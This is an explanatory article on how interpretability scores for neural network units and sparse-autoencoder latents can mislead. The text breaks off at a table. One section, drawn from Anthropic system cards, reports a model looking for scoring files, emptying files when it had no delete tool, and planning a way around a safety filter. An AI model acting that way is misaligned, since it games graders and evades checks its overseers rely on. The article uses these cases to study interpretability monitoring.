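# Summary scores for internal features of neural networks, and how they mislead

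## What a feature score is and what it is used to show

A feature score is a single number that summarizes how one internal part of a neural network behaves. Interpretability researchers, who study how trained networks arrive at their outputs, use these scores to support statements like "this part responds to dogs" or "this part represents deception". Some scores measure how much more strongly a part responds to one kind of input than to others, and some measure how well a written description predicts the part's behavior.

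A network computes its output through layers of arithmetic, and each layer produces a long list of intermediate numbers. A unit is any single number inside the network that varies with the input. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses the term this broadly, to cover a neuron, a channel of an image network or a weighted sum of many neurons. A unit's value on one input is its activation, and the unit fires when its activation exceeds a stated threshold. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a unit in such a model takes a new activation at every token. The same unit may fire on one token in fifty or one in fifty thousand, depending on the threshold the researcher chooses.

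### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

Neurons were the first units researchers tried to interpret, and many were hard to make sense of. The best-known example, a neuron in an image model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. A unit that responds to several unrelated concepts is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single coherent concept is called monosemantic.

The leading explanation for polysemantic neurons has been superposition. On this account a network needs to represent more features (properties of the input, such as "contains a car") than it has neurons, so it gives each feature a direction in the space of activations instead of a neuron of its own. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles to one another, but for far more at nearly right angles. Write v₁, v₂, v₃ and so on for these directions, each of length one,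 and c₁, c₂, c₃ for how strongly each feature is present. The list of activations x is then the sum

x = c₁v₁ + c₂v₂ + c₃v₃ + …

and a later layer can recover the first feature by projecting x onto its direction:

v₁·x = c₁ + c₂(v₁·v₂) + c₃(v₁·v₃) + …

The terms after c₁ are interference. They stay small as long as the directions are nearly perpendicular and only a few features are present at once. Single neurons are still hard to interpret, because many feature directions have a small component along each neuron's axis, so each neuron responds slightly to many features.

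A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small second network that tries to undo this mixing. It rebuilds the model's activations from a few active entries of a large learned dictionary. In the notation of Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, it has two halves:

encoder: z = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

decoder: x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder multiplies the activations x by a table of weights W_enc with one row for each dictionary entry, adds a constant b_enc, and applies a function σ that sets most of the results to zero. The output is a long list, z. The decoder starts from the constant b_dec and, for each entry with a non-zero value in z, adds that value times the entry's column of W_dec. The total, x̂, is the reconstruction of x. Training adjusts the weights so that x̂ comes close to x while z stays sparse.

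Each entry in the dictionary is called a latent. Its encoder row determines when it fires, and its decoder column is the direction it adds to the output. The training objective does not involve human concepts, so a latent is only a candidate for a feature until someone shows that it corresponds to one.

In late 2026 several researchers reopened the question of whether neurons needed replacing. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an October essay from the company Goodfire, argued that superposition was the wrong explanation for the classic image neurons. He estimated that roughly 90 percent of neuron poles in the language model Qwen3-32B have one main job (a pole is one sign, positive or negative, of a neuron's activation). He conceded that this figure depends on the activation threshold and on what one counts as "one thing", and he warned against relying too heavily on any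 single "cleanliness" score. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, similarly say that whether a neuron counts as monosemantic can depend on what one treats as a single concept. Linsefors (2026), in *I don't expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the running list of numbers that every layer of a language model reads from and adds to, but not in the neurons.

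Tigges and colleagues switched off the weakest 92.2 percent of neuron activations in the expert blocks of one model, and its loss, a measure of prediction error, rose by only 2.9 percent. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) then allowed the same 2.9 percent rise in 23 open models. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep at each token fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent as models grew, while the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Large models therefore look simpler than small ones when the result is reported as a share, but harder to read when it is reported as a count.

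### Why researchers need scores

SAE dictionaries are too large for people to read. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) used dictionaries of about 131,000 latents for each layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open model from Google. At one minute per latent, a person would need about 2,200 hours to read a single layer, which is more than a year of full-time work. Paulo and colleagues had a language model write the explanations, and put the cost at $200 for a million latents. Nobody checks that many explanations by hand either, so researchers rely on scores to evaluate them.

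Even simple statistics about a dictionary depend on the text used to collect them. Paulo and colleagues found that, over a sample of 10 million tokens, 30 percent of the latents fired at most 200 times and 15 percent never fired. On text closer to the SAE's training data, those figures dropped to 15 percent and 1 percent.

### Labeled latents in a safety review

Developers have begun to base safety judgments on these labels. In April 2026 Anthropic published the system card (the safety report that accompanies a model) for Claude Mythos Preview. Its researchers had trained an SAE on a middle layer of the model and selected latents for concepts including deception, distress and reward hacking (exploiting flaws in how a task awards points). They sampled transcripts from the model's training, recorded each latent's highest activation in each transcript, and flagged the transcript when that value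 reached the top 1 percent of a calibration set. About one ordinary transcript in a hundred will reach this threshold for any latent, whatever it responds to, so interpreting a flag depends on the latent's label and the review that follows.

The method did find episodes worth knowing about. In one, the model searched the file system for files on how its task would be scored, and found them, while a latent labeled "strategic manipulation" fired. In another, the model had no tool for deleting files, so it emptied them instead, and a latent labeled "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" fired as it considered the plan. Anthropic worried that training on the second episode could teach the model to ignore a restriction that it "internally represents as morally wrong". The transcript alone shows only a workaround, and the idea that the model represented it as wrong comes from the latent's label.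 If that latent also fires on apologies, or on any talk of destroying data, there is much less support for the worry.

Anthropic's researchers knew that labels could mislead in this way. They discarded groups of transcripts in which a latent had fired only because the model was reading about the concept or writing fiction in which a character invoked it. In another case, latents for policy violation and secrecy fired while the model planned a way around a safety filter. A separate tool that describes activations in words suggested that the model regarded its plan as legitimate. Anthropic concluded that the latents tracked getting around a check and did not show that the model thought this was wrong.

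A dictionary can also lack the label that a reviewer needs. In the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic reported that it had failed to measure grader awareness (internal signs that the model expects somebody to grade its work) with SAEs, although other methods found a lot of it. The researchers suspected that either the dictionary had no such latents or their procedure for interpreting latents was inadequate.

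Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which followed in September, describes a review that used natural language autoencoders instead. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) introduced this method, in which one model turns an activation into a written description and another tries to rebuild the activation from the text. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a wider move at the company, away from fully reverse-engineering models and towards monitoring them and tracing the causes of misbehavior. The written descriptions can also mislead, since Anthropic cautions that they sometimes include invented details.

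### Five claims that lean on one number

A high score for a unit, or for a whole dictionary, often has to support one or more of these claims:

1. The unit fires on X.
2. The unit fires only on X.
3. Training produced it: the pattern would be absent from a network that had learned nothing relevant.
4. The model uses it: changing the activation changes what the model does, in the way that the label would lead one to expect.
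5. This dictionary is better than that one.

Each claim needs its own evidence. Activations on inputs that contain X can show that a unit fires on X, but showing that it fires on nothing else requires inputs without X. To show that a result comes from training, a researcher needs a random baseline, which is the same score computed where nothing relevant was learned, such as on a network with random weights.

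To test whether the model uses a unit, a researcher removes its activation (ablation) or raises it (steering) and measures what changes downstream. For example, Anthropic steered a latent labeled "unsafe and risky code" in an episode where Mythos Preview had searched for login credentials. Raising the latent made the search less frequent because the model more often stopped, called the task unsafe and declined. Lowering it also made the search less frequent, but in that case the model pursued the task by ordinary means. The latent does affect behavior, but a reader who had only the label would probably have predicted that raising it would lead to more unsafe conduct.

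A description of a unit's inputs may also miss what the unit does to the output. Paulo and colleagues found a latent that makes the model produce words about reputation, but the text that activates it has no simple description. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) describes a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B that pushes the model towards the word "John", both in the name of the password-cracking program John the Ripper and as the name of the author of the fourth Gospel. An automatic description of when the neuron fires does not mention John.

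Comparisons between dictionaries usually rest on a single number that combines scores for many latents or tasks. Chanin points out that SAE design advances by comparing small changes, such as a different sparsity penalty or a different σ, and that later work builds on whichever variant won. A score that ranks the variants badly therefore misdirects the work that follows.

### Sensitivity and positive predictive value

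Two fractions are the main measures used to support the claims that a unit fires on a concept and that it fires only on that concept. Sensitivity is the share of concept-containing inputs on which the unit fires. Positive predictive value is the share of inputs on which the unit fires that contain the concept. A unit that fires on every input has perfect sensitivity, and a unit that fires only once, on an input containing the concept, has perfect positive predictive value.

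Suppose a researcher has labeled two units "pet" and tests them on six pictures from an example by Oikarinen and colleagues. Three show pets (a dog, a cat and another dog) and three show other animals (a bear, a monkey and a flamingo). The last column gives a common combined score, intersection over union. This is the number of pictures where the unit fires on a pet, divided by the number where the unit fires, a pet appears, or both.

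| Unit | Fires on | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value | Intersection over union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | all six pictures | 3/3 = 1.00 | 3/6 = 0.50 | 3/6 = 0.50 |
| B | both dogs and the bear | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/3 = 0.67 | 2/4 = 0.50 |

Unit A does not distinguish pets from other animals. Unit B misses the cat and fires on a bear. Both have an intersection over union of 0.50. Oikarinen and colleagues tested 18 scores, and intersection over union was one of only five that passed two basic sanity checks. Their version of the example keeps the unit fixed and varies the label. For a unit that fires on exactly the three pets, "pet" and "animal" both get a perfect positive predictive value, while "dog", "cat" and "pet" all get perfect sensitivity.

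Many papers call these two fractions precision and recall, but they differ on which is which, and both usages are correct. If one treats the unit as a detector of the concept, precision is the positive predictive value and recall is the sensitivity. Oikarinen and colleagues treat the label as a prediction of when the unit will fire, so their "recall" is the positive predictive value and their "precision" is the sensitivity.

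Positive predictive value also depends on how common the concept is in the test data. For example, a unit might fire on 90 percent of passages about deception and 1 percent of all others. If half the passages in a test set are about deception, about 99 percent of the unit's firings are correct. In ordinary text, where perhaps one passage in a thousand is about deception, about 8 percent are correct, although the unit's sensitivity is still 90 percent.

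### Reliability and validity

A score is reliable if repeated measurements give the same result, and valid if it measures what its users think it measures. Chanin tests reliability by running the same evaluation on the same SAE with different random seeds, the arbitrary starting numbers that determine, for instance, which latents the evaluation samples. A score that varies a lot between seeds cannot settle a close comparison. A reliable score may still be useless if it isn't valid, as with a latent's position in its dictionary, which is the same every time but measures nothing of interest.

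Validity also depends on the claim, since a score can be a valid measure of whether a unit fires on X without measuring whether the model uses that unit. Validity is harder to test than reliability because nobody has a list of a language model's true features to compare against. Chanin gets around this by training SAEs on artificial activations mixed from 16,384 known directions, then checking whether a score rises when the SAEs recover those directions better. This works for scores that need only activations, but not for ratings of written explanations, because the artificial directions have no meaning for an explanation to describe.

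## How selectivity indices are computed and why they disagree

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the Importance of Single Directions for Generalization*, defined a selectivity index for image classifiers, which compares a unit's response to its preferred class with its response to the rest. They averaged a unit's activation over the test images of each class, took the class with the highest average, and computed

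selectivity = (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

Here μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that activates it most, and μ_rest is its mean activation across all the other classes. In a convolutional network, a channel applies the same filter at many positions in the image, so its activations were first averaged over those positions. The index is 0 if the unit's average is the same for every class, and 1 if the unit is active for only one class.

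Morcos and colleagues modeled the formula on indices from neuroscience. One study they cite, *The Analysis of Visual Motion* (Britten, Shadlen and colleagues, 1992), compared how well single neurons in rhesus monkeys and the monkeys themselves could discriminate weak motion on a noisy display. How well a neuron discriminates depends on how much its response varies from trial to trial. The network index leaves out this variation because it uses only averages.

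The index depends only on the ratio of two averages, r = μ_max/μ_rest, and equals (r − 1)/(r + 1). A unit that responds twice as strongly to its best class as to the rest scores 0.33, one that responds ten times as strongly scores 0.82, and one that responds a hundred times as strongly scores 0.98.

### A high index with few correct firings

Take a test set of 1,000 classes with 50 images each. A unit fires at strength 10 on 10 percent of class A and on 1 percent of all other images, and its activation is otherwise zero. Its mean activation is 1.0 on class A and 0.1 elsewhere, so its index is

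(1.0 − 0.1) / (1.0 + 0.1) = 0.82

The unit fires on only 5 of the 50 images in class A, a sensitivity of 10 percent, despite this apparently strong selectivity. It also fires on about 500 of the 49,950 other images. Only 5 of its roughly 505 firings are on class A, so its positive predictive value is about 1 percent.

For a unit that is either off or on at a fixed strength, let s be its sensitivity, f its false-alarm rate (the share of other images on which it fires) and p the share of all images that belong to the class. Then

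index = (s − f) / (s + f)

positive predictive value = sp / (sp + f(1 − p))

The index doesn't depend on p, so this unit would score 0.82 with 1,000 equally large classes, with ten, or with two. Its positive predictive value would be 53 percent with ten classes and 91 percent with two. A unit that fires on every image of class A and on 10 percent of all other images would also score 0.82, since s is ten times f for both units.

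### Six formulas called a selectivity index

Researchers use the name "selectivity index" for several different calculations. Wang, Rothkopf and Triesch (2017), in *A model of human motor sequence learning explains facilitation and interference effects*, use a formula from earlier work on cells tuned to a direction of motion. The index is (k − Σᵢ rᵢ/r_max)/(k − 1), where k is the number of conditions, rᵢ is the response to condition i, and r_max is the largest of these responses. When the classes are equally large, this simplifies to 1 − μ_rest/μ_max.

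*Olfactory-Inspired Sparse Combinatorial Coding for Low-Resource Named Entity Recognition* (2026) introduces a "Receptor Selectivity Index" for a network that finds names of people, places and organizations in text. The index, 1 − μ_min/μ_max, uses the lowest class mean in place of the mean of the other classes. A unit that responds equally to people and places but never to organizations would get a perfect score of 1.

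In *Auditory processing in the zebra finch midbrain*, the index for two stimuli A and B is the response to A divided by the sum of the two responses, so a unit with no preference scores 0.5 instead of 0. *A neuronal code for object representation and memory* gives the name "category selectivity index" to d-prime (d′), a measure from signal detection theory that divides the difference between two means by the typical spread of the responses:

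d′ = (μ_best − μ_least) / √(½(σ²_best + σ²_least))

where σ² is the variance within a category. *Transient feedforward communication between somatosensory and premotor cortex supports goal-directed behavior* uses 2 × (AUC − 0.5). AUC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a random input of one kind produces a higher activation than a random input of the other kind, with ties counted as half.

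The unit from the example scores anywhere from 0.09 to 1.00 on these formulas:

| Formula | Score with no preference | Score of the example unit |
|---|---|---|
| (μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest) | 0 | 0.82 |
| 1 − μ_rest/μ_max | 0 | 0.90 |
| 1 − μ_min/μ_max | 0 | 1.00 |
| μ_A / (μ_A + μ_rest) | 0.5 | 0.91 |
| d′, best class against least preferred class | 0 | 0.47 |
| 2 × (AUC − 0.5), class A against the rest | 0 | 0.09 |

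The third formula gives 1.00 because there are only about 500 firings across the 999 other classes, so at least one class has a mean of zero. AUC is only 0.545 because 90 percent of class A images and 99 percent of the other images tie at zero.

The four ratio formulas ignore how much responses vary within a class. They also depend on where zero lies. Adding the same positive constant to all of a unit's activations lowers the index, even though the differences between classes don't change. If one mean is negative, the index can exceed 1, and this can happen with any network neuron that can take negative activations. *Cooperative thalamocortical circuit mechanism for sensory prediction errors* displays such values as 1 or −1. For its noisiest recordings, the study instead used a difference divided by the pooled standard deviation, which it found more reliable.

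Because d′ accounts for variability, *Neuronal tuning and population representations of shape and category* reports it alongside the index that Wang and colleagues used. But d′ does not reflect the absolute strength of the response, so multiplying all the activations by a thousand leaves it unchanged. It also summarizes each group by its mean and variance, which poorly describe a unit that is almost always at zero.

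### Thresholds and top-activating images

Another family of measures scores how well a unit's activation identifies members of a class. The strictest is localist selectivity. A unit is localist for a class if every member of the class activates it more strongly than every non-member, so a single image that is an exception disqualifies the unit. A localist unit is the network counterpart of a "grandmother cell", a hypothetical neuron that responds to only one person or object.

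A more lenient measure, usually called precision, uses only the images that activate a unit most. In 2015, Zhou and colleagues showed raters the top 60 images for each unit and called the unit an object detector if more than 75 percent of them shared an object. This is positive predictive value at a very high threshold. Images below the top 60 don't count, so a unit can miss nearly all of the class without lowering its score.

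Informedness is sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate, and researchers often report its maximum over all thresholds. It accounts for missed images and false alarms, but not for how common the class is. The unit in the example has an informedness of 0.09, while the unit that fires on all of class A and on 10 percent of everything else has 0.90. For both units, only about 1 percent of firings are on class A.

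Oikarinen and colleagues designed their sanity checks to catch scores that barely change when a concept's labels are corrupted. One check deletes half of the labels at random, and the other doubles the number of labels by adding random ones. A score should fall in both cases. Suppose that, in a set of 100,000 images, a unit fires on exactly the 100 that contain a concept. Deleting half the labels turns 50 correct firings into false alarms, so positive predictive value drops from 1 to 0.5. Informedness drops only from 1 to 0.9995, because it measures the 50 false alarms as a share of the 99,950 images now without the label.

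Balanced accuracy, which is informedness rescaled to run from 0 to 1, failed one of the two checks both when the unit predicted the label and when the label predicted the unit. AUC and the plain difference between the two means also failed. Rare concepts caused most of the failures. When a concept appeared in more than 10 percent of inputs, nearly every measure distinguished the right label from one that was too broad.

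Besides intersection over union, the scores that passed were the F1 score (the harmonic mean of sensitivity and positive predictive value), Pearson correlation, cosine similarity and the area under the precision-recall curve. Oikarinen and colleagues also tried the measures on units whose concept they already knew, such as a classifier's output units, to see whether correct labels scored higher than wrong ones. On this test, where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0, correlation scored 0.88, intersection over union 0.81, AUC 0.77 and the share of top-activating inputs that fit the label 0.67. The example unit, whose index is 0.82, has a correlation of only 0.03 with class A.

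### The search for object detectors in AlexNet

Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020) compared many of these measures on the same units in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*. They worked mainly with AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 classes. They ran about 1.3 million photographs through it and kept the 721,536 that it classified correctly. They examined 233 units in its last convolutional layer (conv5), 2,738 in the next layer (fc6) and 2,239 in the one after (fc7).

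The class selectivity index was above 0.9 for 1,487 fc7 units, about two thirds of those examined, but only 14 units in that layer had a precision above 0.9. No unit in any layer was localist. The hidden unit with the highest index, 0.94, had a precision of 0.11 in Gale and colleagues' count of its top 100 images, and another with an index of 0.93 had a precision of 0.01. Across units, the index correlated at 0.38 with precision and 0.14 with maximum informedness.

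Unit 1199 in fc6 responds to monarch butterflies. Its index was 0.92, and 59 of its top 60 images showed monarchs. But the collection contained 1,241 monarch images, so a threshold that admits only those 60 images finds 5 percent of the monarchs. The unit didn't respond at all to 72 monarch images. Lowering the threshold to the point of maximum informedness, 0.82, catches far more monarchs, but then nearly all the images above the threshold show something else.

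Unit 255 in fc7 had the highest sensitivity at perfect precision. Its index was 0.90 and its precision 0.97, but at least one image from another class activated it more strongly than 92 percent of the monarch images did. A threshold high enough to exclude every other class would therefore give a sensitivity of 8 percent.

The unit with the highest informedness in the study, 0.91, also responded to monarchs. Gale and colleagues report a very high "false alarm rate" for it, but they use the term for the share of its firings that fell on other classes. The usual false-alarm rate is the share of other-class images that make the unit fire, and it can't exceed 9 percent when informedness is 0.91. Monarchs are so rare in the collection that even a low false-alarm rate leaves most of the unit's firings on other images. At a rate of 5 percent, it would fire on about 36,000 other images and at most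 1,241 monarchs. Gale and colleagues report that, for every unit they tested, at least 96 percent of firings at the unit's best threshold fell on other classes.

They traced part of the disagreement to the many zero activations. Unit 1199 had zero activation on 596,734 images, so its class averages depend heavily on how often it responds at all, whereas precision depends only on its strongest responses. In one artificial case they constructed, a unit that fires on a single image has an index of 1.0, the same as a perfect grandmother cell. In another, a unit that responds strongly to everything, but slightly more to one class, has an index of 0.06 even though all of its top images come from that class.

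A unit with a high index for one class could also have a high index for another. In fc7, the average index was 0.848 for a unit's best class and 0.831 for its second best. One unit scored 0.813 for maypoles and 0.808 for chainsaws, but the most common class among its top images was orangutans.

Gale and colleagues also tested activation maximization, which generates synthetic images that activate a unit as strongly as possible. They showed volunteers panels of these images and asked whether they had an object, animal or place in common. At least 80 percent of viewers said yes for 59 percent of the output units, but for only 4 percent of the conv5 units and 3 percent of the fc6 units. The viewers' interpretations seldom matched the index. For one conv5 unit, viewers saw dogs and the most activating photograph showed a retriever, but the class with the highest mean activation was "monitor".

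### Bus units in GoogLeNet and VGG-16

Gale and colleagues tested whether the problem was specific to AlexNet by examining two later networks, GoogLeNet and VGG-16. They chose units that other researchers had labeled bus detectors using Network Dissection, which measures the overlap between the region of an image where a unit is active and the region that people have marked as containing an object. A unit gets the label if the intersection over union of the two regions exceeds 0.04. The test set had 100,000 ImageNet photographs, 300 of which showed school buses, trolleybuses or minibuses. The table gives the unit with the highest Network Dissection score for buses in each network. One of the GoogLeNet models and the VGG-16 model were trained to classify scenes from Places-365 instead of objects.

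| Network and training images | Selectivity index | Buses among top 100 images | Active on buses | Active on other images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, ImageNet | 0.52 | 0% | 99.0% | 82.4% |
| GoogLeNet, Places-365 | 0.55 | 27% | 100.0% | 91.4% |
| VGG-16, Places-365 | 0.82 | 53% | 99.0% | 49.1% |

The last two columns count any activation above zero as a response. The VGG-16 unit responds to 297 of the 300 buses and to about 49,000 other images, so only 0.6 percent of its responses are to buses. Buses make up a larger share at a higher threshold, as the top 100 images show, but even the best of the 49 supposed bus units that Gale and colleagues tabulated had 58 buses in its top 100.

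They concluded that these networks do not learn object detectors in their hidden layers. They concede that this depends partly on what one means by "detector", and they mention a weaker standard, under which there need only be some threshold where the unit fires on most of the class and most of its firings are correct. They found no unit close to meeting it. The bus test may be somewhat harsh, though, because ImageNet gives each photograph only one label. If a unit fires on a bus in the background of a street scene labeled as something else, that counts as a false alarm.

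### Later comparisons

*Selective Is Selective, or Not?* (Lado and Dobs, 2025) applied four selectivity measures to a version of VGG-16 trained to recognize both faces and objects. A ratio index, with a cutoff that required roughly twice as strong a response to faces, marked up to 20 percent of individual units as face-selective. The other three measures, d′ with a cutoff of 0.65 and two statistical tests, each marked at most 3 percent. When Lado and Dobs combined each filter's responses across the image, d′ marked the most, up to 35 percent of filters. The number of features counted as selective therefore depends on the formula, the cutoff, and whether one counts individual units or whole filters.

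Knauer and Rodner (2026) proposed a new measure in *In Search of Grandmother Cells*. They studied TabPFN, a model that makes predictions from tables of data, and used medical diagnosis codes as concepts. For each concept, they ranked all the neurons by mutual information, which measures how much a neuron's activation reveals about whether the concept applies. They then converted each rank into a "surprisal" that is larger for neurons nearer the top. A neuron's selectivity for a concept is its surprisal for that concept divided by the sum of its surprisals for all the concepts.

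The highest value they found was 0.73, for a neuron associated with congenital malformations, and they concluded that they had found no grandmother cells. This score discards the absolute amount of information, so the top-ranked neuron gets the maximum surprisal even if no neuron carries much information. Knauer and Rodner note that a smaller set of concepts also tends to produce higher values. With only one concept, every neuron that has any surprisal scores exactly 1.

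Some measures need no labels. *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale* (2026) uses excess kurtosis, which is high when most of a unit's values are near the average and a few are extreme. In the Pythia language models and the OpenCLIP image models, excess kurtosis rose with model size for "Rosetta neurons", which have close counterparts in other models, and stayed flat or fell slightly for the rest. A label-free measure can cover every neuron in a model, but it can't show that the inputs producing extreme values have anything in common. For example, a unit that takes the value 10 on a random 1 percent of images and 0 on the others has an excess kurtosis of about 95.

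### Partial detectors can still carry information

A unit that is a poor detector may still provide useful evidence. When the unit in the 1,000-class example fires, the chance that the image belongs to class A rises from 1 in 1,000 to about 1 in 100. That is too low to call the unit an A detector, but later layers take input from many units at once and can combine their evidence.

Suppose a network has 100 such units and, within each class, they fire independently of one another. About 10 of them will fire on a typical image from class A and about 1 on any other image. A rule that requires at least seven to fire will catch about 44 of the 50 images in class A, with about 4 false alarms among the 49,950 others. Positive predictive value rises from 1 percent for a single unit to about 93 percent for the rule. Real units share inputs and tend to err on the same images, so the gain would be smaller.

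Neuroscientists have long made a similar argument about the brain. Jazayeri and Movshon (2006), in *Optimal representation of sensory information by neural populations*, showed that a weighted sum of noisy neurons' responses can give the likelihood of each possible stimulus, which is what an optimal decoder needs. On this view, single units don't need to be good detectors, and it would be surprising if they were.

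Lado and Dobs provide some evidence of this in a network. For each of their measures, they used it to select 96 filters and trained a simple classifier to identify 100 people from those filters' activations. Accuracy was about the same for every measure. The measures may therefore select different filters that are about equally useful. But almost any 96 filters might have worked as well, in which case selecting them for selectivity made little difference to accuracy.

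Gale and colleagues accept part of this argument. They think the monarch unit responds to some unknown visual property that is more common in monarchs than in other classes, and they cite ablation results in which removing selective units most reduced performance on the matching class. Their findings are evidence against the label "monarch detector", but the unit may still help the network recognize monarchs.

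### When a low index hides information

The class selectivity index can also be too low. Morcos and colleagues point out that a unit with a little information about every class would get a low score. The same happens to a unit with a lot of information about many classes. Consider a unit that fires at strength 10 on every image from 500 of the 1,000 classes and never on the rest. Its mean is 10 for its best class and about 5 for the others, so its index is only 0.33. But whether it fires or stays silent, its response rules out half of the classes, which is exactly one bit of information. The unit with an index of 0.82 provides about 0.0002 bits per image on average, because it is almost always silent and, when it fires, the image is usually not from its best class.

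Ten units that each respond to a different half of the 1,000 classes could together identify every class, since ten yes-or-no answers have 1,024 combinations. A researcher who screened a layer of such units with the class selectivity index would find no score above 0.34 and might conclude that the layer held little information about class.

Morcos and colleagues found a milder version of this pattern in trained networks. They used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, to compare networks with and without batch normalization, a common technique that rescales and shifts each unit's values during training. With batch normalization, the channels had much lower selectivity indices but higher mutual information with the image's class. The shift alone could cause some of the drop in the index, because it changes how often a unit is at zero. A change of scale can't explain the rise in mutual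 information. Because of this rise, they suggested that batch normalization encourages channels that carry information about several classes.

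## Whether selective units matter to the network

The batch normalization result led Morcos and colleagues to ask whether networks need selective units at all. Their other experiments had already raised doubts. When they removed units, networks trained on images with shuffled labels, which a network can only memorize, lost accuracy faster than networks trained on correct labels. Among 200 networks trained on the same correctly labeled CIFAR-10 images, the five that generalized best withstood the loss of units better than the five that generalized worst.

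### Removing one unit at a time

Morcos and colleagues measured a unit's importance by setting its activation to zero for every input and recording how much the network's loss rose on test images. They compared this rise with the unit's selectivity index. In a small network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, where 1 would mean that the more selective unit always mattered more. In a convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 it was −0.428, so selective channels tended to matter less. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers, and the later layers showed no relationship. Selective channels were also no more important than others in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet. Replacing the index with mutual information gave similar results.

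Morcos and colleagues concluded that selectivity is a poor predictor of a unit's importance. They also suggested that highly selective units might harm a network. The correlations are weak evidence for that, because removing a harmful unit should improve performance, and they show only that removing selective units does less damage.

### Accuracy on individual classes

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, used the same kind of ablation but measured accuracy separately for each class. One of their networks was a version of AlexNet trained to sort photographs into 365 types of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered the network's overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 percent, but it lowered accuracy on youth hostels by 23 points and on bedrooms by 15. Removing a unit that responded to waterfalls lowered accuracy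 on the waterfall class by 50 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing the unit lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

The overall loss is small mostly because accuracy is averaged over many classes. With 365 equally large classes, a 23-point loss on one class lowers overall accuracy by only 0.06 points. Later accounts often credit gains on other classes instead, but the gains Zhou and colleagues found were slight. Gains can be larger in a small network. In *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019) removed one unit from a digit classifier and saw accuracy on the digit 5 rise by 5.7 points while overall accuracy fell by 25.4.

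The worst-hit of 365 classes will show some loss by chance, so Zhou and colleagues also ablated random directions, each a mixture of many units. The largest loss on any one class was smaller for these directions than for individual units. Picking the worst class therefore does not fully explain the damage from ablating individual units.

Zhou and colleagues found, as Morcos and colleagues had, that removing more selective units reduced overall accuracy less. But the more selective a unit was, the more its removal reduced accuracy on the worst-hit class. Zhou and colleagues then trained a simple classifier to predict that class from the unit's selectivity for every class. On units from networks it had not been trained on, the classifier was right 38 percent of the time, compared with about 0.3 percent for a random guess among 365 classes. Selectivity therefore helps predict which class a unit's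 removal will hurt most, but the prediction was still wrong for most units.

### Redundant units

If two units carry the same information, removing either one may have no effect, even though removing both would do serious damage. Single-unit ablation would then make both look unimportant. Meyes and colleagues found this kind of redundancy in their digit classifier, which had only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing two units together often did more damage than the two separate removals combined.

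Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, dealt with redundancy through cumulative ablation, which removes more and more units in a chosen order. They ranked units by mutual information with the class, and by a selectivity measure based on how far a unit's activity for one class departs from its usual activity. When they ranked all the units of a digit classifier together, removing those with the least mutual information did more harm than removing units at random, which seemed to support Morcos and colleagues. When they ranked each layer separately, however, removing the most informative or selective units generally did the most harm.

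The reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group disappears or reverses when the groups are combined. Suppose an early layer has two units with selectivity 0.1 and 0.2, and removing them lowers accuracy by 4 and 6 points respectively. A late layer has two units with selectivity 0.7 and 0.8, and removing them lowers accuracy by 1 and 2 points. The more selective unit matters more within each layer, but the less selective units matter more across the whole network. Amjad and colleagues found that units in later layers were generally more selective and also more redundant. In the last hidden layer of their CIFAR-10 network, they had to remove about 250 of the 500 units before the network could no longer classify, yet 100 of those 250 were enough for full performance.

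Simpson's paradox can't fully explain the results of Morcos and colleagues, because they also analyzed each layer separately and found no relationship between selectivity and importance in the later layers. Redundancy and batch normalization are two possible reasons. Their convolutional networks used batch normalization, and Amjad and colleagues found only a weak link between selectivity and importance in networks that used it.

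Units can also be important only in combination. Amjad and colleagues give the example of two units that are each on or off, where an input belongs to a class if exactly one of them is on. Together the units determine the class, but neither provides any information about it alone, so a score computed one unit at a time would be zero for both.

### Training networks to be less selective

Even a perfect ablation experiment could not show whether a network needed to learn selective units. Training adjusts all the other weights with a selective unit present, so removing the unit afterwards measures how much the finished network depends on it. A network that had never developed the unit might have found another solution that works just as well.

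Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Selectivity Considered Harmful*, addressed this by changing what networks were trained to do. They added the average selectivity index to the loss:

loss = −log p − αS

Here p is the probability the network assigns to the correct class, and S is the class selectivity index averaged over the units in each layer and then over the layers. S excludes the output layer because a classifier's output units have to be selective. Training changes the weights to reduce the loss, so it pushes selectivity down when α is negative, because selectivity then adds to the loss, and up when α is positive. This works because the index is differentiable, so we can calculate how a small change in any weight would affect it.

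The table shows the effect of reducing selectivity. For each setting, 20 networks were trained from different random starting points. Tiny ImageNet is a set of small photographs in 200 classes.

| Network and images | Mean selectivity | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
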